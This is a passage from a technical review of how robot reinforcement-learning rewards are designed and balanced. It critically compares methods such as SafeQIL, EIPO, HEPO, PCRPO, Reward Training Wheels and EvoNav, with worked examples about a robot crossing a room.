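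Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the same kind of correction on four simulated problems known for reward hacking. In one, self-driving cars kept the average speed on a motorway high by blocking the on-ramp. Residual reward models performed poorly even with many comparisons, because the flawed reward gave too little guidance towards better behaviour. Their own method compares the current policy's attempts with those of a reference policy, such as an existing controller, and it matched or beat every baseline by the end of training. A program again supplied the labels, and none of the problems involved a robot. But the method would suit the room well, because a slow hand-coded planner could supply careful crossings for people to compare, even if the learning robot never made one.

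### Treating unfamiliar states as suspect

Demonstrations can help when an operator knows how to stay safe but can't state the limits. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, which learns from a known task reward and a set of safe demonstrations without the robot ever observing the cost.

SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate φ(s), the probability that a state came from the demonstrations and not from the robot's own attempts. The reward for each step is then a blend:

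R = φ(s) · r_task + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s)

With a task reward of 1, the combined reward is 0.89 in a familiar state with φ = 0.9, 0.15 at φ = 0.5, and −1.97 at φ = 0.1. The task reward's contribution shrinks as the penalty grows, whereas an ordinary combined reward keeps it at full value near danger.

A large payoff later on could still make a trip through unfamiliar states worthwhile. SafeQIL therefore also limits the estimated return from those states. It looks up a similar state in the demonstrations and penalises any estimate above the one for the demonstrated action there. The robot can still learn to return to familiar territory, because doing so restores the task reward. (The published formula selects the demonstrated state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one, so anyone reusing the method should check this step.)

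This classifier is trained without examples of harm, unlike a danger model trained on accidents. It can flag a hazard that no robot has hit, but it also penalises safe areas of floor that the demonstrator had no reason to cross.

### How much task reward SafeQIL gives up

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, using a keyboard to drive the robot. They compared SafeQIL with SAC, a standard algorithm, which they trained on the task reward alone. The table gives averages over three training runs.

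| Task | Cost, SAC → SafeQIL | Change in cost | Task reward, SAC → SafeQIL | Change in task reward | Demonstrator's task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 → 34.2 | −30% | 27.5 → 5.3 | −81% | 11.4 |
| Circle within boundaries | 392.2 → 29.3 | −92% | 58.8 → 27.1 | −54% | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 → 70.1 | −77% | 19.5 → −3.8 | −120% | 14.1 |
| Push a box | 245.4 → 57.2 | −77% | 1.5 → −0.6 | −141% | 7.5 |

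The cost reductions are large, but where task reward fell by more than 100%, the average reward became negative. SafeQIL had mostly stopped doing the last two tasks, so part of its lower cost may come from attempting less. The human demonstrators had zero cost on all four tasks and earned more reward than SafeQIL on three, so the training data already contained a safer and more effective way of doing those three.

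Some of the training was also unstable, which the averages don't show. On the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost across runs was 73, larger than the average itself. Other methods sometimes did better. On the circle task, VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint, had a cost of 5.5 and almost the same reward as SafeQIL.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their method on the goal-reaching task with different parts removed. Removing the penalty for unfamiliar states gave the highest cost, 45.0. Removing the limit on estimated returns gave an average cost of 29.0, below the full method's 34.2, but results varied much more between runs. The penalty therefore seems to provide most of the safety, while the limit makes training more consistent.

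SafeQIL also trains for a million steps in the environment. The costs in the table come from tests after training, so they exclude any violations during it.

### Inferring a limit from rewards the expert passed up

Safe demonstrations show where an expert went, but not whether the expert avoided other places or just didn't need to go there. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses the task reward to tell the two apart. If passing closer to a chair would have saved time and the expert never did it, the expert was probably avoiding that space.

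The program uses the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, then simulates small random changes to the expert's actions, so no robot has to carry them out. It keeps the changes that would have earned more reward than the expert's own actions, including estimated future reward, and trains a constraint network to mark them as unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact, an alternative with a higher reward must break a limit. But a real operator who swings wide out of habit would teach the network a limit that doesn't exist. And if the expert never had a reason to approach the stairs, the demonstrations contain no evidence that the stairs are dangerous. Moving the dock could then make a route near the stairs more rewarding.

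On five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced violations by 35–97% compared with an offline baseline that also had data from possibly unsafe policies. It raised returns on two tasks and traded some return for safety on the other three. Violations still occurred, at a rate of about 15 per 1,000 steps on one task with a four-legged robot.

### What people cannot show or judge

Rare hazards are hard to learn from comparisons because most risky attempts end well. In the room, the short route has a 10% chance of a collision. Raters who judge only what they see will usually see two crossings without a collision and pick the faster one. The careful route then wins about 10% of comparisons, close to the 12% that the uncorrected model predicts, so the labels barely change the balance between the routes.

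The network could still learn that the collision is bad, but that would only recreate an ordinary collision penalty. The penalty must be above 21 to change the robot's route, but Cao and colleagues' correction can subtract at most 1 per step. Rarer hazards may never appear in the data. The 400 comparisons in the window experiment involved 800 clips, so a hazard that occurs in one clip in 10,000 would have had about an 8% chance of appearing in at least one of them. Careful demonstrators rarely supply examples of such hazards either.

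Force is difficult to judge from video because a hard press and a gentle one can look the same. The volunteers in the window experiment saw animations and reward totals. Even a rater who could feel the force would have struggled to teach it to that network, because the simulated state included positions, orientations and gripper opening, but not contact force. A hand-written penalty is better suited to force, while raters can judge what they can see, such as whether the arm came uncomfortably close to someone's face.

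Raters may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Suppose 40% notice that the robot nearly clipped a chair and choose the careful route, while the rest prefer the faster one. The loss is lowest when the faster route's reward is 0.4 higher, so a robot that maximises the reward always takes that route. The Bradley–Terry model treats the split as a sign that the routes are almost equally good, although the minority may have been paying closer attention.

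A single person can also be inconsistent. Papadopoulos and Vouros found that adding demonstrations often made their results less reliable, and they attribute this to the demonstrator's strategy changing between sessions. In the goal-reaching task, increasing the number of demonstrations from 40 to 160 doubled SafeQIL's reward and left its average cost about the same, but increasing it to 320 raised the cost from 34 to 44.

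For safety, it may help to ask raters separately whether either clip looked dangerous. A designer can then review every clip that anyone flags, so the majority's preference for speed doesn't hide the warning.

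## Setting the balance between the two rewards

A second reward, whether it comes from accidents, behaviour or people, needs a weight, and the range of weights that work can be narrow. In the room-crossing example, the danger model's penalty worked only with a weight between about 0.9 and 1.1. A designer can keep the weight fixed, change it on a schedule, or have a program adjust it during training.

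### One weight for the whole of training

Vulin, Christen and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Learning of Robot Manipulation Tasks via Tactile Intrinsic Motivation*, trained a simulated arm to push, slide or pick up objects with the reward

r = 0.75 r_task + 0.25 r_touch

The researchers found the weights by experiment. The task reward is 1 on each step that the object is at its goal. The touch reward is 1 on each step after the total contact force in the attempt passes a threshold, which is 10 N for pushing and picking up and 3 N for sliding. The touch reward is a hand-written rule, not a learned reward, and is meant to get the arm to handle the object, not to prevent harm.

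The exact weights probably mattered little here. Once the arm passes the threshold, it earns 0.25 per step whatever it does next, so the bonus can't distract it from the goal. The touch reward sped up learning, though least on the sliding task. But the rule doesn't encourage gentleness, since a single 11 N blow earns the same bonus as a 1 N push held for 11 steps. Vulin and colleagues also had to place the sensors carefully, because otherwise the arm could earn the bonus by pressing on the table.

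A fixed weight is harder to choose for a learned reward, because the reward's typical size changes as its model trains. For example, a bonus for novelty shrinks as the robot's surroundings become familiar. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested several weights for such a bonus on a selection of Atari games, and none helped in every game. Making the bonus about as large as the game reward improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge.

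### Raising the penalty as the robot improves

In the room, the collision penalty c must be below 10 for the novice robot and above 21 for the trained one. No constant penalty can meet both conditions, but a penalty that rises as the robot trains can meet each in turn.

Suppose a robot on the long route reaches the dock with probability q and has a collision with probability p. Its expected return is 10q − 4 − pc, and standing still returns −6, so moving is better only if

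c < (10q + 2) / p

The designer can estimate q and p from recent attempts. In the table, c is half of this ceiling or 30, whichever is smaller. The skill levels in the three middle rows are invented.

| Reaches the dock | Collides | Ceiling for c | Penalty used | Return from moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 10 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 45% | 35% | 18.6 | 9.3 | −2.75 |
| 60% | 20% | 40 | 20 | −2.0 |
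| 80% | 10% | 100 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 2,400 | 30 | 5.85 |

Moving gives more reward than standing still in every row. At the final penalty of 30, a trained robot gets 5.85 on the long route and 5.0 on the short one, so the rewards favor the longer, safer route.

The designer can set the penalty above 30. Even at 1,200, the penalty that matched a tolerance of one collision per hundred crossings, a trained robot earns a higher return by taking the long route (0) than by staying parked (−6).

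The main risk is that c passes 21 too late. Until it does, a robot that can drive both routes earns more reward on the short one and may settle on it. If the robot has almost stopped trying the long route by the time the penalty makes that route the better one, the increase in c will have little effect. The robot should therefore still be exploring when c passes 21.

### Learning the task before the behaviour

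Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, automated a schedule of this kind. They divide the reward into a base part for the task and an auxiliary part for how the robot should behave:

r = (1 − w) r_base + w r_aux

Training starts with w = 0. Once the robot has learned the task, the program raises w to its target value, either in one step or gradually.

The program saves the two parts of the reward separately for every step, so it can recalculate the combined reward of old attempts using the current w. This would help with the timing problem in the room, because the robot's early trips along the long route would start to count in that route's favour as soon as the penalty rose, even if the robot rarely took that route any more. The method needs a learning algorithm that can train on old data.

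The program decides when to switch by fitting a trend line to the recent base reward and waiting until it flattens. Because the line is also flat before learning starts, the program requires the base reward to be more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned. This second test fails if rewards are negative. For example, if a random policy averages −1, the threshold is −1.5, which the robot exceeds before learning anything. A designer whose reward includes step penalties could instead require a fixed improvement over the random policy.

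The schedule raised the average success rate on four simulated arm tasks from 62.1% to 97.6% with a target weight of 0.25. On a simulated mobile robot, it raised success from 52.4% to 65.8%. Freitag and colleagues, who used three random seeds, found the largest benefit where the auxiliary terms discouraged the exploration needed to learn the task. Success still fell at higher target weights.

These results support the idea that a penalty can be introduced too early. They are weaker evidence about safety, because people wrote both parts of the reward, and for the arms the auxiliary part covered jerk, effort and smoothness, not collisions. With w = 0 in the first stage, the robot also has no incentive to behave carefully. That may be fine in a simulator, but a physical robot would need a small penalty from the start or a separate safety system.

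### Letting a constraint set the weight

With a constraint, the designer states the result they want and the program works out the weight. It raises the weight while the robot breaks the constraint and lowers it when there is room to spare. This adjustable weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. For a limit ξ on expected cost V_c, the usual update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c − ξ))

where η is the step size. The robot then trains on its reward minus λ times the cost, so λ takes the place of the collision penalty c.

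In the room, this update can raise the penalty fastest when the robot is least able to cope with it. With a limit of 0.01 collisions per attempt and a step size of 20, a novice that collides half the time raises λ by 9.8 per update. After two updates λ is 19.6, above the novice's ceiling of 10, and standing still becomes the better choice. The robot then has no collisions, but λ falls by only 0.2 per update, so it takes 48 updates to get back to 10. Starting with a loose limit and tightening it later would reduce the problem.

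A constraint can protect the task instead of safety, so a designer needs to check what each method keeps within bounds.

### Setting a floor under each designed reward

In 2009, Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, used designed rewards as limits on an intrinsic one:

maximise ρ₁(θ) subject to ρᵢ(θ) ≥ Gᵢ for every designed reward i

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, ρ₁ is the average intrinsic reward, every other ρᵢ is the average of one designed reward, and Gᵢ is the floor for that average. A floor can protect task performance or safety, depending on what the designed reward measures.

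When the policy reaches a floor, the program removes the part of the update that would push it through:

θ ← θ + α₁Pg₁ + α_d d

The gradient g₁ is the direction that raises the intrinsic reward fastest, and P projects it onto the directions that leave the reward that has a floor unchanged. The term d corrects the policy if its reward has fallen below a floor, and α₁ and α_d are step sizes.

Suppose a policy has two parameters, speed and steering accuracy. The intrinsic reward's gradient is g₁ = (3, 1), so it favours going much faster and steering a little better. A safety reward has the gradient g₂ = (−1, 0), so it favours slowing down. With one active floor, the projection is

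Pg₁ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂ = (3, 1) − (3, 0) = (0, 1)

The robot improves its steering and keeps its speed.

The multiplier here is −(g₁·g₂)/|g₂|², or 3. The program recalculates it from the gradients each time, so it doesn't have to build up over many updates. A positive multiplier means the floor is limiting the robot's improvement. If the multiplier is negative when the projected update reaches zero, the robot can improve by moving away from the floor, and the program drops that constraint.

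Uchibe and Doya tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm with four objects within reach. The intrinsic reward, a hand-written function of distance, encouraged the arm to touch any of them. One designed reward was positive for a square and negative for a star. When the floor on this reward was 0, the arm touched the star early in training but learned to avoid it after about 1,000 attempts. When the floor was 0.5, the arm gradually stopped touching anything but the square.

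An average floor of this kind would let an arm keep touching the star as long as it touched the square often enough to make up for it. Harm therefore needs its own reward and its own floor, so that good results elsewhere can't offset it.

### Protecting the task from the added reward

Chen and colleagues designed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) for cases where a learned bonus distracts from the task. Its objective is

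maximise J_combined(π) subject to J_task(π) = max J_task

where J_combined is the expected return on the task reward plus the added reward, J_task is the return on the task reward alone, and max J_task is the highest task return that any policy can achieve. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so the program trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses it as a reference. The main policy trains on

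(1 + α) r_task + r_added

and the multiplier α changes by

α ← α − β(J_task(π) − J_task(π_task))

where π_task is the reference policy and β is the step size. In practice the program uses a cautious estimate of the difference in brackets, and α can't fall below zero.

If the main policy earns 4 points less task reward than the reference and β is 0.1, α rises by 0.4. Starting from 0.5, this cuts the added reward's weight relative to the task from 0.67 to 0.53. EIPO can therefore suppress an added reward that hurts the task, but it can't raise the weight above its value at α = 0, so a designer should start with a generous weight.

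The main tests of EIPO added a learned novelty bonus to the game score, based on the same kind of copying error that MORSE uses to find unfamiliar reward weights. Across 61 Atari games, an EIPO run had a 65% chance of beating a run trained on the game score alone, while a run with a fixed weight on the bonus had a 49% chance. EIPO also had a 59% chance of beating a run whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, so exploration counted for less, but in Carnival it fell, and the score jumped near the end. Fading out the added reward is therefore a reasonable default, but not always the best choice. The gains were less consistent with a different curiosity bonus.

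EIPO can be harmful if the added reward is there for safety. Suppose the room's designed reward has no collision penalty, and a danger model subtracts 2.5 on the short route and 0.25 on the long one. With α = 0, the long route wins by 5.75 to 5.5. But its task return is 6, and the reference policy earns 8 on the short route. With β = 0.1, one update raises α to 0.2, and the returns become

short: 1.2 × 8 − 2.5 = 7.1
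long: 1.2 × 6 − 0.25 = 6.95

The robot now prefers the risky route. EIPO has worked as intended, because the danger penalty was reducing the task reward. Safety often does.

### Improving on a hand-written heuristic

Lee, Hong and Agrawal, in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, changed the reference policy in 2024. Their method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), adds a hand-written heuristic reward, such as one for moving towards a cabinet handle. Its objective is

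maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

J is the task return, H is the return on the heuristic reward, and π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. As in EIPO, the main policy's task reward has a weight of 1 + α. The update is

α ← α − (η/2)(D₁ − D₂)

D₁ estimates how much more task reward π earns than π_H, using attempts by π. D₂ estimates how much more π_H earns than π, using attempts by π_H. D₂ is the same difference with the opposite sign, so (D₁ − D₂)/2 averages the two estimates. Each policy collects half of the attempts and both learn from all of them, so the second policy doesn't require extra data.

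The new reference suits robots better because a policy trained only on a rare success signal often learns almost nothing. On 29 simulated tasks, with scores scaled so that the heuristic reward alone gets about 1, HEPO scored 1.13, a fixed-weight sum 0.84, EIPO 0.27 and the task reward alone 0.17. Potential-based shaping scored 0.02, but Lee and colleagues used each heuristic reward directly as the potential. The heuristic rewards weren't designed for that use, so the score is weak evidence against potentials that are.

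They also asked 12 graduate students to write heuristic rewards for opening a cabinet. HEPO beat training on the heuristic alone with nine of the 12 rewards. Two of the others had a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and HEPO did no better than a random policy with either. HEPO guarantees little when the heuristic is this bad, because the reference policy also fails and a useless policy then satisfies the constraint.

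HEPO and EIPO both protect task performance, but their main results don't include any measure of harm. If the heuristic reward includes a safety penalty, HEPO can suppress that penalty too.

### Protecting safety when the gradients conflict

Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a constraint that does protect safety, because it keeps expected cost below a limit. Their method, PCRPO, needs no multiplier. (The paper prints the ordinary multiplier update with its sign reversed, so the penalty would fall when cost was too high. The version given earlier has the correct sign.)

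PCRPO sets a band around the cost limit. Above the band, the program only reduces cost, and below it, the program only increases reward. Inside the band, it does both. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that the angle between them is over 90 degrees, it projects each one so that it no longer works against the other, then averages the results:

g = ½(g_r⁺ + g_c⁺)

In the speed and steering example, the reward gradient is (3, 1) and the direction that reduces cost is (−1, 0). A plain average gives (1, 0.5), which speeds the robot up and raises the cost. The projected gradients are (0, 1) and (−0.1, 0.3), which average to (−0.05, 0.65). The robot steers better and slows down slightly, so a small enough step improves both reward and safety.

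Gu and colleagues argue that projection also gives a longer update than plain averaging when gradients conflict. This is true if the two gradients are the same length, but not in general, and in this example the length falls from 1.12 to 0.65. The reason to use the method is therefore the direction of the update.

In simulation, PCRPO kept a hopping robot within its speed limit and achieved more reward than two other constrained methods, which struggled to stay within the limit. To encourage exploration on two other tasks, Gu and colleagues switched on the safety part only after 640,000 steps. This delay resembles the two-stage schedule and has the same drawback on a physical robot.

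| Method | What it maximises | What must hold | What the constraint protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchibe and Doya | Intrinsic reward | Each designed reward stays above its floor | The task or safety, depending on the floors |
| EIPO | Task and added rewards | Task return matches the best possible | The task |
| HEPO | Task and heuristic rewards | Task return at least matches heuristic-only training | The task |
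| PCRPO | Task reward | Expected cost stays below a limit | Safety |

A designer can set a minimum task return and a limit on collisions, then maximise the learned reward within those bounds. In the room example, a minimum return of 5 and a limit of 0.01 collisions would work, since the long route has a task return of 6 and averages 0.005 collisions. EIPO would require a task return of 8, which only the short route reaches. Enforcing that requirement together with the collision limit would make both constraints' multipliers keep rising, because no policy could satisfy both.

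### A teacher that resets the weights

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Training Wheels*, hand the weights to a second learning program, called the teacher. The robot is the student, and its reward is

r = r_primary + w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K

The primary reward is for reaching the target. As in MORSE, the program learns only the weights. Every weight stays between 0 and 1.

In each round, the teacher receives a record of recent weights, primary rewards and auxiliary rewards, and chooses new weights. The student trains with them, and the primary reward it then earns is also the teacher's reward. Both programs use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the teacher learns by trial and error which weight changes help the student.

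In the navigation task, reaching the target earned 20 and a collision subtracted 2 before weighting. Because the weight couldn't exceed 1, the teacher could weaken the collision penalty but couldn't raise it above a tenth of the target reward. A designer who uses this method should therefore set each safety term to the highest value it might need.

Wang and colleagues compared the teacher against fixed weights chosen by experts and against random weights. In navigation, success meant reaching the target without a collision, and off-road it meant getting there without rolling over or getting stuck.

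| Simulated result | Teacher | Expert weights |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation success | 82.67 ± 1.95% | 80.32 ± 1.98% |
| Off-road success | 76.67 ± 2.72% | 34.44 ± 9.56% |
| Off-road mean roll | 5.52° | 5.47° |
| Off-road mean pitch | 6.06° | 5.33° |

The abstract describes these as improvements of 2.35% and 122.62%, but the first is a difference in percentage points and the second is a relative increase. The second gain is 42.23 percentage points.

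The navigation gain is little more than one standard deviation, and the paper doesn't report a significance test. The off-road gain is much more convincing. Its averages and spreads are consistent with three sets of 30 trials, in which the teacher succeeded 22, 23 and 24 times and the expert weights 7, 10 and 14 times. It is unclear whether each set came from a separately trained policy. The paper's text also puts the expert weights' peak during training at only about 20%, which doesn't match the 34.44% in its results.

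Random weights did worse than expert weights on both tasks, so changing the weights isn't enough by itself. But the experiments don't include a comparison with fixed weights equal to the teacher's average. The off-road weights all began near 0.5 and stayed between about 0.32 and 0.65. If constant weights in that range worked as well, the benefit would come from a better starting balance, not from adapting it.

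### The physical test and the falling safety weight

Wang and colleagues then ran the off-road policies on a one-tenth-scale vehicle crossing a bed of rocks. The teacher's policy succeeded in all five trials, the expert-weight policy in two and the random-weight policy in one. If the teacher's and expert-weight policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about one time in six (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.17). With ten trials each and the same success rates, the p-value would have been about 0.01.

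In the physical test, mean roll was 4.8° with the teacher's policy, 47.4% lower than the 9.12° with the expert weights. Mean pitch was nearly the same, at 7.09° with the teacher's policy and 7.33° with the expert weights. The simulation showed no improvement in roll or pitch, so the physical roll result needs repeating before a designer relies on it.

The weight on the roll and pitch penalty rose from 0.47 to 0.55, then fell to 0.42. Wang and colleagues compare this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. In the room, the penalty should instead rise as the robot improves and stay high. The patterns differ because the teacher earns reward only when the student reaches the target. Once the vehicle can usually get there, a strong tilt penalty doesn't increase the teacher's reward unless tilting stops the vehicle from arriving. The falling weight is therefore not evidence that an experienced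 robot needs less protection. A teacher for a safety-critical robot should earn its reward when the student succeeds safely, and each safety term should have a minimum weight.

### Other ways to automate the choice

In *InterReal*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the teacher idea to a humanoid robot that copies human movements to pick up and push boxes. People wrote the reward terms, and a second learning program set their weights using tracking errors, such as how far the box was from its target position. Liang and colleagues report that these weights worked better than fixed ones in simulation, and they ran the resulting policies on a physical Unitree G1. The second program is again judged on accuracy, so it would raise the weight of a term that protects the motors or a bystander only if doing so also reduced tracking error.

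A language model could also act as the teacher. At intervals, it would read a summary of training, including success rates, collisions and the current weights, and propose new weights. It wouldn't need to learn from scratch how weights affect behaviour, and the designer could give it instructions in plain words. But the weights it proposed would still need checking, as GPT-5's reward for the two-legged walker did.

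Ordinary code can check the weights before the robot trains on them, whatever method proposed them. In the room example, the code could reject any penalty above the robot's current ceiling. Once the penalty has passed 21, the code could also block any decrease while the robot can still cross safely.

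## Counting how much manual tuning is saved

People usually tune a reward by training a robot, watching what it does, changing a number and training again. The claim that over 90% of practitioners work this way comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), where 22 of 24 people answered yes to the question "Did you use trial-and-error to refine your reward function?"

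All 24 respondents had designed a reward in the past year, and half had most recently designed one for a robotics task. They came from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US universities. With so few respondents, the 92% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 98%. The survey also didn't cover how long the tuning took or how many training runs it used. It is evidence that trial and error is common, but it doesn't measure how much work a new method would save.

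Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience design a reward for a small grid world, where an agent has to drink before it can eat. Each person tried an average of 4.1 different rewards in an hour. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy failed when the food and water were in opposite corners. The main cause was scoring each situation by how good it seemed, without considering how the scores add up. One participant gave 0.3 points for every step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and drink forever. A method that only speeds up tuning could help people who make this mistake reach the wrong reward sooner.

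### What to count

An account of the tuning saved should first list every number, label and rule that a person still supplies. It should then count the training runs, including the abandoned ones. It should also report how much searching went into the hand-tuned reward used for comparison, because a learned reward can easily beat a formula that nobody tried hard to improve.

Tuning even one number by hand can take many attempts. Pham and colleagues used 60,000 attempts to test four values for the collision penalty on their simulated arm, not counting any repeats.

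The table applies this account to one method from each family.

| Method | What people still supply | Training for one task | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fear (danger model) | Task reward, crash signal, fear radius, penalty weight, phase-in period | One run, with the danger model learning alongside the policy | A plain DQN, and one that trains on its crashes more often |
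| MORSE (bi-level learning) | Up to nine reward terms, a success test, a range for the weights, the interval between jumps | One long run with repeated policy resets | Hand-tuned weights |
| Residual reward models (preference correction) | A first reward, 500 to 10,000 comparisons, a cap on the correction | One run | The first reward alone, or a reward learned entirely from comparisons |
| Reward Training Wheels (teacher-set weights) | Primary reward, every auxiliary term and its size, a range for the weights | One run, with teacher and student learning together | Fixed weights chosen by experts |

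The last column names the competitors, but "hand-tuned" and "chosen by experts" aren't budgets. They could mean three attempts or three hundred.

MORSE's success test also came from hand-tuned policies, so someone had already done the tuning that MORSE is meant to replace.

Comparisons take time as well. At ten seconds each, the 400 comparisons that volunteers made for the window-opening task would take a little over an hour, and 10,000 would take about 28 hours. Labelling may still be preferable to manual tuning if the raters don't need to know anything about reinforcement learning.

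Wang and colleagues report that, compared with expert weights, their teacher made training 35% faster in navigation and three times as fast off-road. This saves computer time, but not the human work listed in the table.

### Removing a choice or moving it

Some methods that supposedly remove a choice only replace it with others. In the room-crossing example, the danger model replaced one number the designer had to set, the fixed collision penalty, with three: a fear radius, a weight λ and, once false alarms appeared, a threshold.

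Those numbers aren't equally hard to choose. The threshold can be anywhere from 0.05 to just under 0.5 without changing which route is best, so a rough guess will do. But even with a good threshold, λ has to be between 0.8 and about 1.1. The danger model has made the problem solvable, which no fixed penalty could do, but it hasn't saved much tuning. An account of the tuning saved should therefore give the range over which each number works, as well as how many numbers there are.

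Bi-level learning moves the choice between safety and speed into the outer measure. If that measure is safe success, the trained robot scores 99.5% on the long route and 90% on the short one, so the search favours the long route without anyone setting a collision weight. However, safe success counts a collision and a late arrival as equally bad. If a collision breaks a vase and a late arrival wastes a minute, the designer has to specify how much worse the collision is, which means setting a collision weight by hand in the outer measure.

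A manual choice is eliminated only if nobody has to make it again for the next task, but replacing it with an easier choice can still help. For example, most people could say how many collisions per hundred crossings they would accept, but few could say how many reward points to subtract for a collision.

### Replacing weights with limits

*Constraints as Rewards* asks people for limits and has a program work out the weights. It sets the ordinary reward to zero and trains the policy on

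Σ λ_m E[Σ γ^t g_m(s_t, a_t)]

where each g_m measures how far the robot is inside limit m and λ_m is that limit's Lagrange multiplier. (The published objective maximises over the multipliers, which would lower a multiplier when the robot broke its limit, but the algorithm in the same paper updates them in the right direction.)

The task was to make Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs, stand up from varied poses. People set limits on its final joint positions, its final tilt, falls, floor contact and the speed of its hip joints. The joint limits apply to each leg separately, so the program sets at least 16 weights from five kinds of limit. Most of the limits are in physical units, so an engineer can, for example, choose a maximum joint speed of 2 radians per second by looking at the hardware, without training anything.

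In simulation, the method reached the upright pose, while policies trained with five hand-written rewards did not. The comparison was fair in one respect, because the constrained policy used only the pose and fall limits. But all five rewards had the same fall penalty, and the paper doesn't report a tuning budget for them. It also states that another reward might work.

Adding the joint-speed limit cut the highest speed from 8.9 to 1.1 radians per second, and with all five kinds of limit it was 1.7. Floor contact was harder to prevent, at 0.6 with every limit in place, against a limit of zero. The paper labels this figure a percentage, but an average over ten runs reported to one decimal place could also mean contact in six of the ten runs, which would be much worse.

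The final policy then got the real robot to stand up from all 19 poses tested, nine of which were chosen to be difficult. This is a strong result for a method with no hand-set weights, although the hand-written rewards weren't tested on the real robot.

Some tuning moved to the learning algorithm. Two existing constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CaT, failed to learn the task from the same limits, and training had to start near the upright pose and then move to poses further from it. Limits also don't suit some goals, such as walking as fast as possible, where the paper suggests combining them with a reward.

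### Using one reward and many starting states

Reward tuning often makes up for poor exploration, since a robot that never reaches the goal needs rewards for partial progress. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniReset, which varies where the robot starts instead. Some simulated attempts begin with the arm far from the object, others with it close by, with the object already in its grip, or with the task nearly finished. The robot learns the last part of the task first and works backwards, without anyone programming that order.

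All six tasks, which included inserting a peg, screwing in a table leg and stacking cubes, used the same hand-written reward. It gives 1 for success, up to 0.1 each for approaching the object and moving it towards the goal, and small penalties for fast or jerky movement. It subtracts 100 for an unsafe or physically invalid state. For each new task, a person specifies the object, its goal positions and the robot's workspace, but doesn't set new weights.

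OmniReset outperformed three methods that each used 100 successful demonstrations. One of them, the most useful comparison, had the same learning algorithm as OmniReset but started its attempts from states in the demonstrations. It made some progress on the easy versions of the tasks and struggled on the hard ones. Narrowing the range of grasps in OmniReset's starting states slowed learning and lowered success.

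This is good evidence that starting states matter. The evidence about the weights is weaker. Yin and colleagues say that moderate changes to them made little difference, but their main ablations vary the grasps and the number of parallel simulations, not the weights.

On a real arm, a camera-based version succeeded about 85% of the time at inserting a peg, 56% at screwing in a leg and 15% at inserting a drawer. A policy that imitated 100 real demonstrations succeeded about 2% of the time on each task, but the camera-based version learned from far more data, 80,000 simulated attempts.

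Much of the remaining human work was outside the reward. Yin and colleagues tuned the controller by operating the arm by hand, measured its joint friction and adjusted the gripper's force and speed. For safety, they also put an invisible buffer around the wrist camera in simulation, narrowed the wrist's range and reduced vertical movements to prevent excessive force. Listing only the reward weights would leave out these sensible precautions. The reported results don't include collisions or contact forces, so they can't show whether the fixed reward is safe enough.

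### Letting a language model write the reward

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the design by having a language model write the whole reward as code. The simulated robot has to cross a space with up to 20 moving people.

The search works on eight candidate rewards at a time. For ten generations, it checks whether each candidate ranks recorded attempts in the same order as a simple rule (success above progress, progress above collision), and the language model alters or combines the candidates. This stage trains no policies. The search then uses each reward to train a small policy for 8,000 steps, and the language model edits the reward code after seeing the results. After 16 rounds of this, the search does three more with full training runs of 10 million steps.

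When the people moved unpredictably, the final reward raised success from 89.4% to 93.2% and cut collisions from 7.9% to 4.5%, compared with a hand-written reward for the same policy network. But the robot spent 7.7% of its time intruding on people's predicted paths, up from 4.2%. (Elsewhere the paper gives success rates of 84.3% for the hand-written reward and 91.2% for EvoNav, without explaining the difference.)

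The increase in intrusion shows that one of the choices moved from people to the language model. People picked the metrics, but the model set the trade-off between them when it edited and ranked the rewards. Nobody had to state how many intrusions they would accept to avoid one collision, so nobody checked whether the model's trade-off was acceptable.

People also supplied the recorded attempts, the ranking rule, the prompts and a first reward. The printed code for that first reward has mistakes. Its progress term never uses the goal's position, and the code uses the robot's y-coordinate as its radius. If this is the code that ran, the search recovered from a very poor start.

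Zhao and colleagues report that their method takes 9.2 GPU-hours and costs under $5, compared with 36 GPU-hours for CARD, another method that uses a language model. But they also describe putting all eight rewards through three full training runs, for a total of 240 million steps. Finishing those in 9.2 hours would require more than 7,000 steps per second, so the reported figure may not include the last stage. Anyone budgeting for the method would need to check this. Skipping the last stage would be risky, because that stage reduced collisions from 5.9% to 4.5% while barely changing the success rate.

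### What a fair comparison would hold equal

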